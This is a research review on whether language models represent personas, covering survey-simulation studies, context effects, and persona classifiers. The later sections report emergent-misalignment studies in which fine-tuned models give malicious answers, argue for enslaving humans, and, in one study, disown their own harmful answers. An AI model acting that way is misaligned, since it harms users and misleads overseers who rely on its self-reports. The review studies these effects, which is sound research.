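A purely statistical method can reproduce correlations between survey answers without representing a persona. A Gaussian copula draws a set of correlated random numbers and converts each one into the survey answer at the same rank, which reproduces both the frequency of each answer and the strength of each correlation. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) tested 37 models on a 68-item survey of 263 Lithuanian employees, using the profiles of 100 of them. On a combined score for frequencies, correlations and other features, the best model reached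 0.81, a copula fitted to other respondents reached 0.82, and the real answers of the same 100 people scored 0.89. Because the copula contains no information about any individual speaker, a good score on such a measure does not show that a model represents individual people.

The score may also be too coarse for fine rankings. In *Probable but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) revised the scoring and found that a second group of 100 real employees did worse than the best models. They also tested 14 "decision models", which return a separate set of probabilities for each item. Of 47 ordinary models, which wrote all 68 answers in one text, 33 matched the pattern of human correlations better than any decision model did. This fits the idea that earlier answers help keep later ones consistent with a single respondent, but the two kinds of model also received different prompts, and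 the researchers say their design cannot separate the causes.

### Studies that assign no persona

Few studies leave the model's persona unassigned and keep all the answers from each questionnaire together. The closest is *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024), in which Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg gave GPT-3.5 and two versions of GPT-4 two personality questionnaires (60 and 42 items) about 400 times each, without assigning a persona. They then looked for factors, underlying traits that make groups of answers rise and fall together.

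They did not find the human traits. One version of GPT-4 gave the same answer to some items every time, which made the analysis impossible. For the other two models, answers to the questionnaire on dark traits such as sadism were too weakly related to suggest any common factor. The other questionnaire produced factors, but not the ones that appear in people. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a review, reports the same poor fit in other work.

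This counts against a common mixture of personas in those two models, such as a kind one and a cruel one, because the answers about cruelty would then have moved together. It is much weaker evidence against rare personas. If a persona appears in 1% of conversations, a sample of about 400 has a 98% chance of including it, but the four or so conversations you would expect it in would barely affect the correlations. If it appears in 0.1%, the chance of including it is only about a third.

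The design is also less suited to this purpose because Peereboom and colleagues drew a different temperature between 0 and 1 for each response, so some conversations were more random than others for reasons unrelated to personas. The models they tested are also long out of date.

Other studies that don't use profiles lack sets of answers from the same conversation. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) gave 45 questionnaires to 50 models and found one dominant dimension in the answers, but it asked each item in a separate request. It also compared the models with one another, and models can differ along a dimension even if each has only one persona.

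### Agreement, copying and consistency

Answers within a conversation can be highly correlated without any persona, for instance if the model's tendency to agree or disagree with everything varies between conversations. Vogelsmeier and colleagues found that answers from all five of their models leaned towards agreement.

Reversed statements help distinguish a mixture of personas from a tendency to agree or disagree with everything. Suppose five statements are about enjoying company and five are about enjoying solitude. A mixture of an outgoing and a withdrawn persona gives a correlation of −0.90 between the number of agreements in each set. If the model instead agrees with nearly everything in half of its conversations and nearly nothing in the rest, the correlation is +0.90. The reversed statements should avoid the word "not", because a model that overlooks it will appear to agree with both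 sides. For example, "I enjoy being alone" is safer than "I do not enjoy parties".

It is harder to exclude the possibility that the model is copying its earlier answers. If it tends to repeat its last answer, neighbouring statements will have more similar answers than distant ones, whereas a persona would link answers equally at any distance. The tester can check for this difference by shuffling the order of the statements. But if the model copies the general pattern of all its earlier answers, as in the urn example, distance makes no difference, and this test cannot distinguish copying from a persona.

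The tester can check for this by starting some conversations with five obvious facts, such as "Water is wet", and others with five obvious falsehoods. The answers to these have nothing to do with how sociable the speaker is. If the model then agrees with more statements about parties after the facts than after the falsehoods, it is copying its earlier answers.

The most difficult false positive comes from post-training, which may teach an Assistant to stand by what it has already said. Such a model could answer the first statement about parties at random, then give matching answers to all the others, including the reversed ones. This effect was strong in Shkolnikov's experiment, where the model picked an option at random and, with that choice left in the conversation, stuck to it in about 99% of the branches.

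If the model has learned an outgoing persona from many writers, a few answers about parties should also change its humour, its style and its answers on topics with no obvious connection to parties. A model that only avoids contradicting itself should show little change in these. The tester can therefore help distinguish the two by disguising some items so that the trait they measure isn't obvious.

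*Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* used disguised items of this kind to study values rather than personas. Models answered them less consistently than the original items. The study also compared base and post-trained versions and found that post-training strengthened the pattern of answers to the original items but not to the disguised ones. So post-trained models probably owe part of their consistency on standard questionnaires to recognising what the questions are about.

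Even a link between answers on distant topics needs to be compared with the same link in real people. Bang and colleagues' simulated partisans had opinions that were much more consistent with one another than real people's are, which suggests a stereotype more than any individual writer.

Repeating the test on the base model removes the effects of post-training, but some tendency toward consistency remains, because the base model learned from the writing of people, who usually avoid contradicting themselves.

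## Drawing personas out with context

A neutral prompt mostly brings out a model's default persona. A tester can look for others by adding text to the prompt, such as a job title, a life story, a page of somebody's writing or a chat about chess. These additions often change the model's answers considerably. It is harder to show that they draw out a persona learned from the training text, because the answers may come from the added text itself.

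### How context shifts the weights

On the mixture account, context changes how probable each persona is. Suppose a model has an outgoing persona that always answers 5 and a withdrawn one that always answers 1, with equal weights. If the conversation opens with an anecdote that the outgoing persona is three times as likely to tell as the withdrawn one, the outgoing persona's weight rises from 50% to 75%, and the average answer rises from 3 to 4. But every answer is still a 1 or a 5, so the tester needs to compare the whole distribution of answers in each context, not just the average.

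Average agreement rates for several statements can help test whether a model is a mixture of two fixed personas. In such a mixture, changing the context changes only the personas' weights, so the rates for all the statements have to move together, in fixed proportions. If a chat about music changed the answers about parties but not those about risk, and a chat about chess did the reverse, two fixed personas could not explain the results. This check works even if each statement comes in a fresh conversation. It is better at ruling out two personas than at confirming them, because one person's mood could also move all the answers together.

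Two runs about the same shy accountant can disagree without either being wrong, and the weights determine how often. If half of the shy accountants in the training text want higher taxes, two runs will disagree about taxes with probability 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 50%. If a longer context narrows the speakers to a group in which 95% want higher taxes, the probability falls to 2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5%. Kang and colleagues say a long life story approximately "freezes" the persona to one person. When the description is short, they advise adding each newly revealed trait to the context before asking the next question, since nothing else carries it over. *Anamnesis* (2026), a platform for simulated surveys, does this by default.

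Post-trained models' answers often vary much less than this reasoning suggests. In *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026), 30% of the combinations of question and prompt produced exactly the same score in all 50 conversations. But the scores did not match those published for the patients, so repeatable answers can still be wrong about the person.

The main kinds of context differ in how much they tell the model and in how they can mislead a tester:

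| Context | What the model reads | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Trait description | A sentence or a list of attributes | Many people fit it, and the answers may only repeat it |
| Life story | Pages of first-person narrative | If a model wrote the story, there is no real person to check the answers against |
| Writing sample | Posts or dialogue by one person | The answers may copy the person's topics and vocabulary |
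| Change of language or topic | Text that names no traits | Scores may move without any change of persona |

### From descriptions to life stories

*Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories* (2024) drew on about 10,000 life stories written by language models and put one before each set of survey questions. Compared with earlier prompting methods, the stories brought the distribution of answers up to 18% closer to that of real respondents and made the answers up to 27% more consistent.

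These stories were short because each came from a single request. *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas* (Kang, Moon and colleagues, 2025) instead had base models answer a series of open-ended interview questions, keeping all earlier answers in the context. A second model rejected answers that contradicted the story or contained stray text such as computer code. This produced about 40,000 stories averaging 2,500 tokens each.

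The researchers wanted to know whether a model answers as a member of a group would ("deep" binding) or as outsiders imagine a member would ("shallow" binding), so they asked about subjects on which insiders and outsiders differ. For example, American Democrats and Republicans both overestimate how willing the other party is to subvert democracy, so a simulated Democrat should make the same mistake about Republicans. With the long stories, the distribution of answers was up to 87% closer to the human one than with other methods, and both the length and consistency of the stories mattered.

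This is better evidence than a model calling itself outgoing after reading that it is outgoing, since a life story is unlikely to include how the speaker thinks the other political party sees them. But Kang, Moon and colleagues matched stories to survey respondents by demographic traits such as age and party, and compared groups. The results show that the simulated Democrats resembled Democrats as a group, but can't show that any one story led the model to represent a particular person correctly.

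### Contexts that have nothing to do with values

An early experiment showed that a model's scores can move even when nobody tries to change its persona. Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*, gave a version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5 two questionnaires, one on ten personal values and one on six cultural values. They varied the context in three ways:

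- a short conversation about chess, history, a poem, grammar or a joke
- the format of the question, such as a chat message or a piece of Python or C++ code
- the first paragraph of the Wikipedia article on a musical genre, such as jazz or gospel

They asked each question separately, took the model's most probable answer, and repeated this with 50 orderings of the answer options. The conversation topics and the formats significantly changed the scores on all 16 values. The music paragraphs changed all but power, power distance (acceptance of unequal power) and masculinity. Some shifts make intuitive sense, such as higher indulgence after a conversation about jokes than after one about grammar. Others are odder, such as the drop in benevolence when the question came as C++ code.

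Kovač and colleagues also compared these shifts with changes in people, using Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation. The largest shift in the model had a d of 5.86, while the largest change in the human studies, one of which followed people from age 20 to 28, was 0.53. The shifts don't depend on this comparison, which exaggerates how much more the model changed than people did. The human standard deviation reflects how much people differ from one another, whereas the model's reflects only the order of the answer options, and a smaller standard deviation makes d larger.

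The experiment is good evidence against treating a score from one context as the model's personality, but weaker evidence that the model has several whole personas. Each question came in a separate request, so the results can't show whether the shifted answers fit together as one person's would. A single person might also give more indulgent answers after telling jokes. Kovač and colleagues prefer the word "perspective" to "character" because it also applies to things like log files, which have no personality.

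A change of language raises the same problem. Shao and colleagues found higher extraversion scores in Chinese, but the difference could come from a different mix of speakers, the translation, or different habits in using rating scales.

### When the model's own answers are the context

In a long questionnaire, the model's earlier answers become part of the context. *CAPE*, published in August 2025, measured this effect in seven models using 120 Big Five items. Keeping the earlier questions and answers in the conversation usually made repeated runs more alike. When the order of the answer options changed, GPT-4-Turbo gave the same score in all three runs on 45% of items without the history and on 91% with it. The history also changed the trait scores, most strongly in GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4-Turbo.

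The runs may have become more alike because earlier answers keep the model in one persona, or because the model copies those answers. To separate these explanations, the researchers falsified the history so that every earlier answer was option C, "neither accurate nor inaccurate". The models had originally chosen C for only two or three of the 120 items. With the false history, Gemini-1.5-Flash and Llama-3.1-8B chose C for every item, so their answers came entirely from copying. The two GPT models chose it for 30 to 35 items, so something else affected most of their answers. *CAPE* attributes this to an intrinsic personality, although a fixed preference for certain answer options could have the same effect.

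These models are all old now, but the false history is still a useful control. Bigelow and colleagues put examples of a persona's answers in the prompt and guarded against copying in another way. The persona would say "yes" to half of the statements and "no" to the rest, so a model could not match it by repeating one word.

Greater consistency does not make a simulated person much more accurate either. When GPT-4-Turbo played 32 fictional characters, keeping the history reduced its average error against human ratings of them only from 6.67 to 6.42, while random answers had an error of 8.21. Self-reports can also stay the same while behaviour changes. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models' descriptions of their assigned personas hardly changed between the 6th and 18th turns of a conversation, but observers' ratings of some personas drifted. The tester should therefore score what the persona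 writes as well as its self-reports.

### How far the effect of a trait carries over

If a phrase such as "comfortable with risk" picks out a stable kind of person, it should have a similar effect in different prompts. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, tested this in September 2026 with 57 attributes and seven pairs of open models, each consisting of a base model and a post-trained version. Every question had two possible answers, A and B. The effect of an attribute was the change in

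log(probability of A / probability of B)

when one value of the attribute, such as a high tolerance for risk, replaced another, with everything else in the prompt kept the same.

Zhou and colleagues, who summarise persona effects as "predictable without being portable", then tried to predict how post-training would change these effects on new questions. In OLMo-3, separate multipliers for each attribute and type of question worked better than one multiplier for everything, so post-training had not simply made the model more or less responsive to personas. But multipliers borrowed from the other six pairs predicted OLMo-3's behaviour worse than its own did. When the prompt was reworded, a pattern learned from the old wording and rescaled to fit the new one predicted worse than one learned from the new wording, in all six pairs tested. Changing only the examples in the prompt, or the country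 it mentioned, often worsened predictions less.

In base models, adding a trait to a detailed description of a person also produced only 2% to 10% of the effect the trait had alone. The mixture account could explain this, because a detailed profile has already ruled out most speakers, so one more fact changes the weights less. But the length of the prompt or the position of the added sentence could also be responsible, and effects this small are sensitive to rounding in the computer's arithmetic.

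A strong effect can also be unrealistic. On American survey questions, the models correctly predicted which of two groups would agree more only 57% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Two halves of the human sample agreed with each other 95% of the time. So if a model answers very differently as a young person and an old one, the tester still has to check whether young and old people really differ in that way.

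### Recognising an assigned persona

Another approach is to give models several personas and test whether a classifier can identify from the text which one was writing. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (Roytburg and Ippolito, 2026) did this with a simulated social network. Five models wrote about 145,000 posts and comments using 43 personas taken from accounts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. A classifier that used only the frequencies of words and short strings of letters identified the right persona 32.6% of the time, compared with 2.3% for guessing. Accuracy within each model was 9 to 22 times the chance rate.

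The model was much easier to recognise. The classifier picked the correct model out of five 92% of the time, and 90% of the time for personas it had not seen in training. When the researchers averaged each model's writing under each persona, the closest match to each average was usually the same model under a different persona, rather than a different model playing the same persona.

Wigler and Tsfasman, in *Reach Into The CHOIR* (September 2026), found a weaker persona signal. They gave nine models five invented personality profiles and asked for ranked lists of ideas in response to 100 open-ended prompts. Their classifier identified the model 87.7% of the time, against about 11% for guessing. With the model held fixed, it identified the persona 32.3% of the time, against 20% for guessing. When it compared lists from all nine models at once, the differences between models outweighed those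 between personas, and accuracy fell to 10.1%.

The 32.6% accuracy is 14 times the chance rate, while the 32.3% accuracy is only 1.6 times the chance rate. The tasks also differed, because Roytburg and Ippolito used posts in which a persona could return to its favourite subjects, while Wigler and Tsfasman asked every persona the same questions.

In both studies, the prompt already described the persona. Roytburg and Ippolito gave each model the account's name, its biography and up to five of its earlier posts, and reminded it of the persona before every turn. One biography mentions "visibility strategies" and "platform economics". If the model writes about visibility and platforms, a classifier can identify the persona from these topics, even if the model has no internal representation of such a person.

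Wigler and Tsfasman checked for direct repetition by removing ideas that closely resembled the wording of the profiles. Accuracy fell from 32.3% to 31.8%, 30.3% and 28.4% as they removed more, so repetition was not the whole explanation. However, personas were easier to recognise in the models whose lists stayed closest to the profiles' wording. A model can also follow a description without repeating it, for instance by listing insurance and locks after reading that the speaker is anxious. These results show that a persona prompt affects what a model writes, but not that the model had learned that persona from its training text.

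### Recovering traits from a person's writing

It is harder for a model to copy its answers from a prompt that contains someone's writing than from one that lists traits. *Personality Latents* (Cho and Cheong, October 2026) tested a version of this idea on real people. The method represents each person as 128 numbers, called a latent. A small network turns the latent into 24 vectors that go before the prompt and act like an instruction. Training adjusts each person's latent to make that person's posts more probable, and to make it predict those posts better than another person's latent does. The language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, does not change, and the method never uses personality labels.

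A second network estimated a latent for each of 360 people left out of this training, using up to 32 of the person's posts, and 60 further adjustments improved the fit. The model then answered everyday questions, such as how it would react if someone cancelled a plan at the last minute. A scorer trained only on human writing rated the traits in the answers, and Cho and Cheong compared these ratings with each person's recorded traits.

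The results were clearest on the four either/or scales of the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator, a popular personality test. The table gives the AUC, the chance that the scorer correctly ranks two people, one picked at random from each end of a scale. Guessing gives 0.5.

| What the model received | Everyday questions | Interview questions aimed at traits |
|---|---|---|
| The person's latent | 0.754 | 0.782 |
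| A description of the person's predicted traits | 0.651 | 0.655 |
| Five of the person's posts | 0.592 | 0.656 |
| Another person's latent | 0.499 | 0.468 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.528 | 0.556 |

The fourth row is the most important control. The model still received a latent, but from the wrong person, and the match disappeared, so the signal must come from the individual's writing. The comparison with five posts is less fair, because the latent could draw on many more posts.

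The Big Five traits were much harder to recover. In a collection of student essays, no method reached an AUC above 0.601. In a set of posts with numerical Big Five scores, the highest correlation between predicted and recorded traits was 0.208, and correlations for the latents ranged from 0.135 to 0.204. The Myers–Briggs labels came from forum users' own reports, and Myers–Briggs has weaker scientific support than the Big Five.

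The latents also did not transfer well to another model. With a new connecting network, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached an average AUC of 0.592 with the right person's latent and 0.492 with the wrong one, but on extraversion the wrong latent did slightly better, at 0.580 against 0.529. The measured traits were also not the main way the latents differed. None of the ten largest patterns of variation among the latents was significantly related to a Myers–Briggs scale, although a linear readout trained on the labels could recover all four scales.

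Cho and Cheong acknowledge that their scorer may partly respond to topic and vocabulary. When they scored the answers to the everyday questions with a text encoder not designed to recognise writing style, the AUC fell from 0.754 to 0.686, still the highest of any method. A latent also differs from ordinary context, because optimisation can find an input that makes the model write like someone even if no normal text would.

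### Withholding traits and testing them

A stronger design gives the model some facts about a real person and tests it on others:

1. Collect writing and questionnaire answers from real people, and repeat the questionnaire a few weeks later. How well people agree with their own earlier answers sets a realistic ceiling for the model.
2. Give the model part of this material, such as a person's writing about work and their answers about sociability. Withhold their answers about risk, humour and politics, and remove any passage that states them outright.
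3. Ask the withheld questions in several separate conversations for each person.
4. Compare the model's answers with that person's own. Repeat the test with another person's writing, with only a short demographic description, and with nothing at all.
5. Fit an ordinary statistical model that predicts the withheld answers from the supplied ones, and see whether the language model does better.

The last step matters because traits are related in the population. Suppose 60% of outgoing people and 40% of withdrawn people like taking risks. Anyone who knows this can be right 60% of the time by guessing "yes" for every outgoing person and "no" for every withdrawn one. The language model has to be right more than 60% of the time to show that it has picked out individuals.

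The tester should also check that the traits are not too strongly correlated, as opinions were in Bang and colleagues' simulated partisans. Kang and colleagues note the same problem with personality traits in simulated questionnaires. They suggest that answering a single item requires only text that links a personality to one self-description, while reproducing a correlation requires text that links it to two at once, which is rarer.

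Two of the studies each use part of this design. Kang, Moon and colleagues asked about attitudes that the life stories were unlikely to state, but compared the answers with those of groups rather than individuals. Cho and Cheong checked individuals and included the wrong-person control, but did not remove statements about the tested traits from the posts, so a post saying "I hate parties" could give the model much of the information that an extraversion test is meant to measure.

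## Personas that surface or take hold through training

Further training changes the network itself, whereas a prompt changes a model's behaviour only while it is in the model's context. Training therefore allows a different test for hidden personas. Suppose an Assistant averages 3 on extraversion, and a developer trains it on a few thousand lively answers about cooking. Afterwards it also tells more jokes and says it enjoys parties and taking risks. The cooking answers contained nothing about parties or risk, so the model had probably learned from its original training text that these traits go together.

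This alone would not show that the model had learned a whole persona, because it might only have learned that certain kinds of language occur together. The tester also has to check whether the new behaviour is consistent, as one person's would be. The evidence for such consistency is mixed in the best-studied example.

### From insecure code to general malice

Betley and colleagues reported an example, emergent misalignment, in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code containing a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming and argued for enslaving humans.

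Researchers usually measure the effect by sampling 30 answers to each of eight open-ended questions. A second model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (how harmless it is) and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and then gave them this test. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were misaligned. The rate stayed below 0.5% in versions trained on good advice in the same fields, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the effect.

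Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the code experiment with a control group trained on secure code. GPT-4o's average alignment score was 93 before training, 96 after training on secure code and 68 after training on insecure code. The average of 68 can also mislead, because its standard error of 2.2 over 240 answers implies a standard deviation of about 34 points. The answers must therefore have ranged from harmless to very harmful, so the malicious character, if there is one, had not fully replaced the Assistant.

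### The toxic persona feature

Most of these experiments train on answers written by a model that was told to give bad ones. Those answers might carry traces of a malicious character, which the new model would copy. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, addressed this by using reinforcement learning to reward OpenAI's o3-mini for wrong answers it wrote itself. A reward is a single number, so it contains no style to copy, yet the model still became broadly misaligned. Its private reasoning sometimes mentioned having a "bad boy persona" or being "AntiGPT". This is probably the best evidence that training drew on a character the model had already learned.

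The researchers also looked for that character inside GPT-4o. They extracted its features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network in which only a few features are active at once. They trained it on activity produced by text from GPT-4o's original training data, then searched its 2.1 million features in three steps:

1. They measured each feature's average activity on 44 questions before and after the harmful training, and kept about 1,000 features whose activity had risen.
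2. They added each feature's direction to the activity of the original GPT-4o while it answered, which is a form of steering.
3. They kept the ten features that produced the most misaligned answers while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.

The "toxic persona" feature was the most effective. In a collection of web text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. In chat records, it was strongly active on prompts to play a character who ignores the rules. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed their misalignment.

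The feature's activity rose when only 5% of the training examples were bad, but misaligned answers did not appear until bad examples made up 25% of the health advice data or 75% of the code data. A persona can therefore become more active inside a network before a questionnaire detects it.

It is less clear that the feature represents a complete character. Several of the other nine features concerned sarcasm. Different harmful datasets also produced different patterns of bad behaviour, and no single feature matched any of these patterns. For example, steering with the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more crimes but did not make it less accurate.

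Vetter and colleagues found similar features in open models. In Gemma 3 27B, adding one feature's direction made 62% of answers misaligned, compared with at most 35% after harmful training. Features picked at random from those that had changed almost never had this effect. In Gemma 2 9B, three features produced different characters, including one who wanted the world to worship it and one who lectured people on how men and women should behave. This looks more like several personas than a single misaligned one.

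They then searched a million web pages for text that strongly activated these features, and found many stories about villains and domination. But training on the human-written pages, reformatted as replies, produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and in that case about a third of the answers were incoherent. Training on new questions and answers that a model wrote based on such pages produced a rate as high as 10.4% in Gemma 3, compared with 4.0% when the pages were chosen at random.

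Vetter and colleagues suggest, as one interpretation, that training attaches an existing persona to the Assistant, and that model-written examples point to that persona more efficiently than human-written pages do. The human-written pages may also have failed simply because they did not read like replies. The developers have not published their training data, so outsiders cannot check whether the models learned their villainous personas from these pages.

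Training can also weaken the Assistant's usual character. OpenAI's follow-up study, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, examined features that became less active during harmful training. Strengthening these features reduced misalignment, but for many of them, weakening caused little misalignment. This suggests that losing some of the Assistant's helpfulness is usually not enough to cause misalignment, and that something else has to become stronger too.

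The change is easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned GPT-4o on secure code, and after 35 steps of four examples each, only about 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Correct health advice worked almost as well, at 0.5%. This makes sense if both characters are already in the network, because a few examples only have to make the Assistant more likely again. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found quick reversals, but it found no stable internal change that went with misalignment and suggests that the effect may come partly from quirks of the datasets and the grading.

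### Why an open request limits the spread

If a programmer slips a security flaw into your code without telling you, you might distrust them in other matters, but you would learn nothing about their character if you had asked for flawed code to use in a class. The selection account applies the same reasoning to training examples.

Suppose a helpful persona is initially 1,000 times as likely as a malicious one. The malicious persona adds an unrequested flaw 50% of the time, and the helpful one does so by accident 5% of the time. Each flawed example multiplies the odds of the malicious persona by 10, so three examples make the two equally likely. If the user asks for the flaw, both personas might comply 90% of the time. Each example then multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.9 = 1, so even 6,000 examples leave them unchanged.

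Betley and colleagues tested this by changing the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was still insecure, but the broad misalignment did not appear. Developers can apply the same idea through inoculation prompting, in which they openly request the bad behaviour in the training prompts and leave the request out when people use the model.

The result fits persona selection well, but the model may instead have learned a narrow rule, to write flawed code when asked, without drawing any conclusion about who the Assistant is. A tester could distinguish these explanations by varying the stated reason for requesting the flaw. Training the model to provide flawed code for a class should teach the same narrow rule as training it to provide flawed code for a bank robbery, but only the second suggests a malicious Assistant.

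### One character or a general tendency to do harm?

Narrow training might cause broad misalignment by strengthening a general direction for harmfulness in the network, without involving a character. Soligo and colleagues reported that models trained on different harmful datasets changed in nearly the same internal direction, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 (1 means the same direction, and 0 means unrelated directions).

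Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, found that this agreement depends on the type of training data. In Olmo 3.1 32B, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but the directions from bad medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. When they removed the medical model's own direction from its activity, misaligned answers fell from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised them to 15.3%, so one universal direction cannot explain these results.

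Different kinds of bad advice may still share a mechanism. In *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026) set a small number of a model's parameters to zero before training it on bad advice. The model still learned to give the bad advice but became less misaligned elsewhere than it otherwise would have, and parameters chosen using one subject often worked for another. Removing the parameters that help a model comply with harmful requests did not reduce this wider misalignment, so emergent misalignment is more than a general ability to write harmful text. However, all three subjects were forms of advice (medical, financial and sports), and Li and colleagues also found the most agreement among forms of advice.

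Li and colleagues propose that misalignment spreads more to prompts that resemble the harmful training examples. They gave the trained models 822 prompts from real chats and used the model's internal activity before that training to measure how far each prompt was from the harmful examples. Closer prompts tended to get more harmful answers, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harm. When they instead told models without the harmful training to be evil, distance had no consistent effect. They conclude that a general evil persona does not fully explain emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that a model's activity before narrow training could predict its alignment scores afterwards.

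This is good evidence that the Assistant does not turn into a villain in every context, but weaker evidence against personas in general. On the mixture account, a persona's probability depends on context, so a character that learned to answer medical questions badly should appear more often when the question sounds medical. An instruction to be evil comes before every prompt, so there is less reason to expect distance to matter. The strong correlation was also calculated from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, so predictions for individual prompts are probably less accurate.

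Even when a model is broadly misaligned, its descriptions of itself may not match its behaviour. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) trained a separate copy of Qwen 2.5 32B on each of six harmful datasets. They then showed each copy descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled.

After training on bad financial, medical or sports advice, the model chose the misaligned system in 96–100% of trials. After training on insecure code, security advice or legal advice, it always chose the aligned one. Yet for 97% of the test questions, the version trained on security advice gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts. When asked which of two answers it would be more likely to give, the insecure-code version recognised 97% of its own harmless answers but only 14% of its very harmful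 ones.

The second group may lack a consistent character, or it may have a deceptive one, which would also claim to be good and disown its harmful answers. Either way, the results show that asking a model who it is can give a false picture.

Costa and Vicente argue that harmful training also damages a model's ability to play personas. They assigned 100 personas to GPT-4o and gave each a Big Five questionnaire ten times. Before training, 30% of the answers were a 1 or a 5. This rose to 60% after training on insecure code and fell slightly, to 27%, after training on secure code. Answers by the same persona to the same question also became less consistent, although training on secure code caused much of this effect too. GPT-4o showed no statistically detectable loss on a general knowledge test, so a general decline in ability probably doesn't explain the results.

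If an Assistant answered 3 on a five-point scale before training and answers 1 or 5 afterwards, it may only have stopped using the middle of the scale. A tester could easily conclude instead that training had revealed a withdrawn persona and an outgoing one. To tell the difference, the tester could check whether the extreme answers fit together within a conversation, including answers about subjects that the training did not cover.

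Costa and Vicente also compared the trained models with models told to play a toxic character. Those playing the toxic character gave low scores to care and fairness on a moral questionnaire, while most of the models trained on insecure code still gave them high scores. So the training had not simply switched the Assistant to that character. These studies suggest that harmful training draws on traits the model had already learned, but they do not show that those traits belonged to one complete persona.

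### A persona planted on purpose

Nobody knows exactly which characters GPT-4o learned from its training text. Minder and colleagues avoided this problem by inventing a persona and adding its first-person reflections to a tenth of the training documents, a method they call Synthetic Persona Pretraining. They trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens. Another model wrote the reflections, guided by a constitution that listed the persona's values. The reflections averaged 53 tokens and made up about 0.5% of the training text. A special marker before each one signaled a change of speaker.

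One version of the model was trained on the reflections throughout its initial training, and another only in the final stage. Both learned from the same text, differing only in timing. In one of the moral dilemmas used to test them, an AI system discovers that a drug trial used fabricated results and must decide whether to report them, even though patients would then lose access to the drug. Across such dilemmas, the early version avoided the risky choice more often, by about 19 percentage points. Among smaller models, with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens of training text, the gap was only about 4 points.

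Post-training then had to connect this persona to the Assistant, a step Minder and colleagues call persona binding. They used 300,000 example conversations whose replies expressed the persona's values. When they trained on ordinary replies to the same prompts, the planted values no longer gave the early version its advantage in the dilemmas. Using the same marker before the Assistant's replies made little difference. A tester who examined only the Assistant after ordinary post-training could wrongly conclude that the model had never learned the persona.

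The researchers also tested whether the persona could give the Assistant a trait that post-training had left out. The reflections often cited articles of the constitution by number. For each of five articles, the researchers removed every post-training example that cited it. The early version still cited that article at 21% of its usual rate on average, while a model that had never read the reflections did not cite it at all, so the citations must have come from the initial training. This is a clear case of a planted trait surfacing in the Assistant, although most of the usual citations disappeared and citing rules is only a small part of a character.

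The grammatical person of the reflections mattered as well as their content. In the smaller models, rewriting them in the third person removed most of their benefit on a test of the constitution's values. This suggests that the models learned more from a speaker expressing values than from a description of those values, though first-person text also looks more like an Assistant's replies, which may help explain the difference.

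These personas were easier to learn than natural ones because a marker identified the speaker every time and one model wrote all the reflections from one set of values. An outgoing writer on the web has no such marker and may appear in only a few documents. The experiment shows that a persona can form during initial training and stay hidden after post-training, but not how often this happens with ordinary text.

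### Training on one kind of text at a time

Training on parts of a corpus separately is another way to find out what it contributes. In *Experiences Build Characters* (March 2026), Wang, Zhuang and Liu continued the initial training of the base model Llama-3-8B on different kinds of text, such as classic books, legal documents and technical forums. They trained 11 versions on equal amounts of text and measured each version's Big Five traits with about a thousand questions.

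| Model | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama-3-8B | 3.13 | 3.25 | 3.33 | 3.14 |
| Classic books | 3.12 | 3.19 | 3.16 | 2.75 |
| Legal documents | 2.77 | 3.10 | 2.96 | 2.85 |
| Medical papers and Wikipedia | 3.27 | 3.46 | 3.16 | 3.15 |
| Technical forums and computer code | 3.00 | 2.99 | 2.91 | 2.82 |

The researchers interpret these differences as distinct personalities, but some are no larger than chance would produce. If the questions were divided evenly among the five traits, each score averages about 200 answers. With a standard deviation of about 1.3, the standard error of each score is 1.3/√200, or 0.09. Eleven models with identical traits would typically show a gap of about 0.29 between the highest and lowest scores. The gap for extraversion was 0.25. The gaps for openness and conscientiousness were about 0.5, which is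 harder to attribute to chance.

The original Llama-3-8B's individual answers had averages from 3.07 to 3.33 and standard deviations from 1.32 to 1.44. Picking numbers from 1 to 5 at random would give an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.41. The model's scores may therefore provide very little evidence of any persona, even a moderate one.

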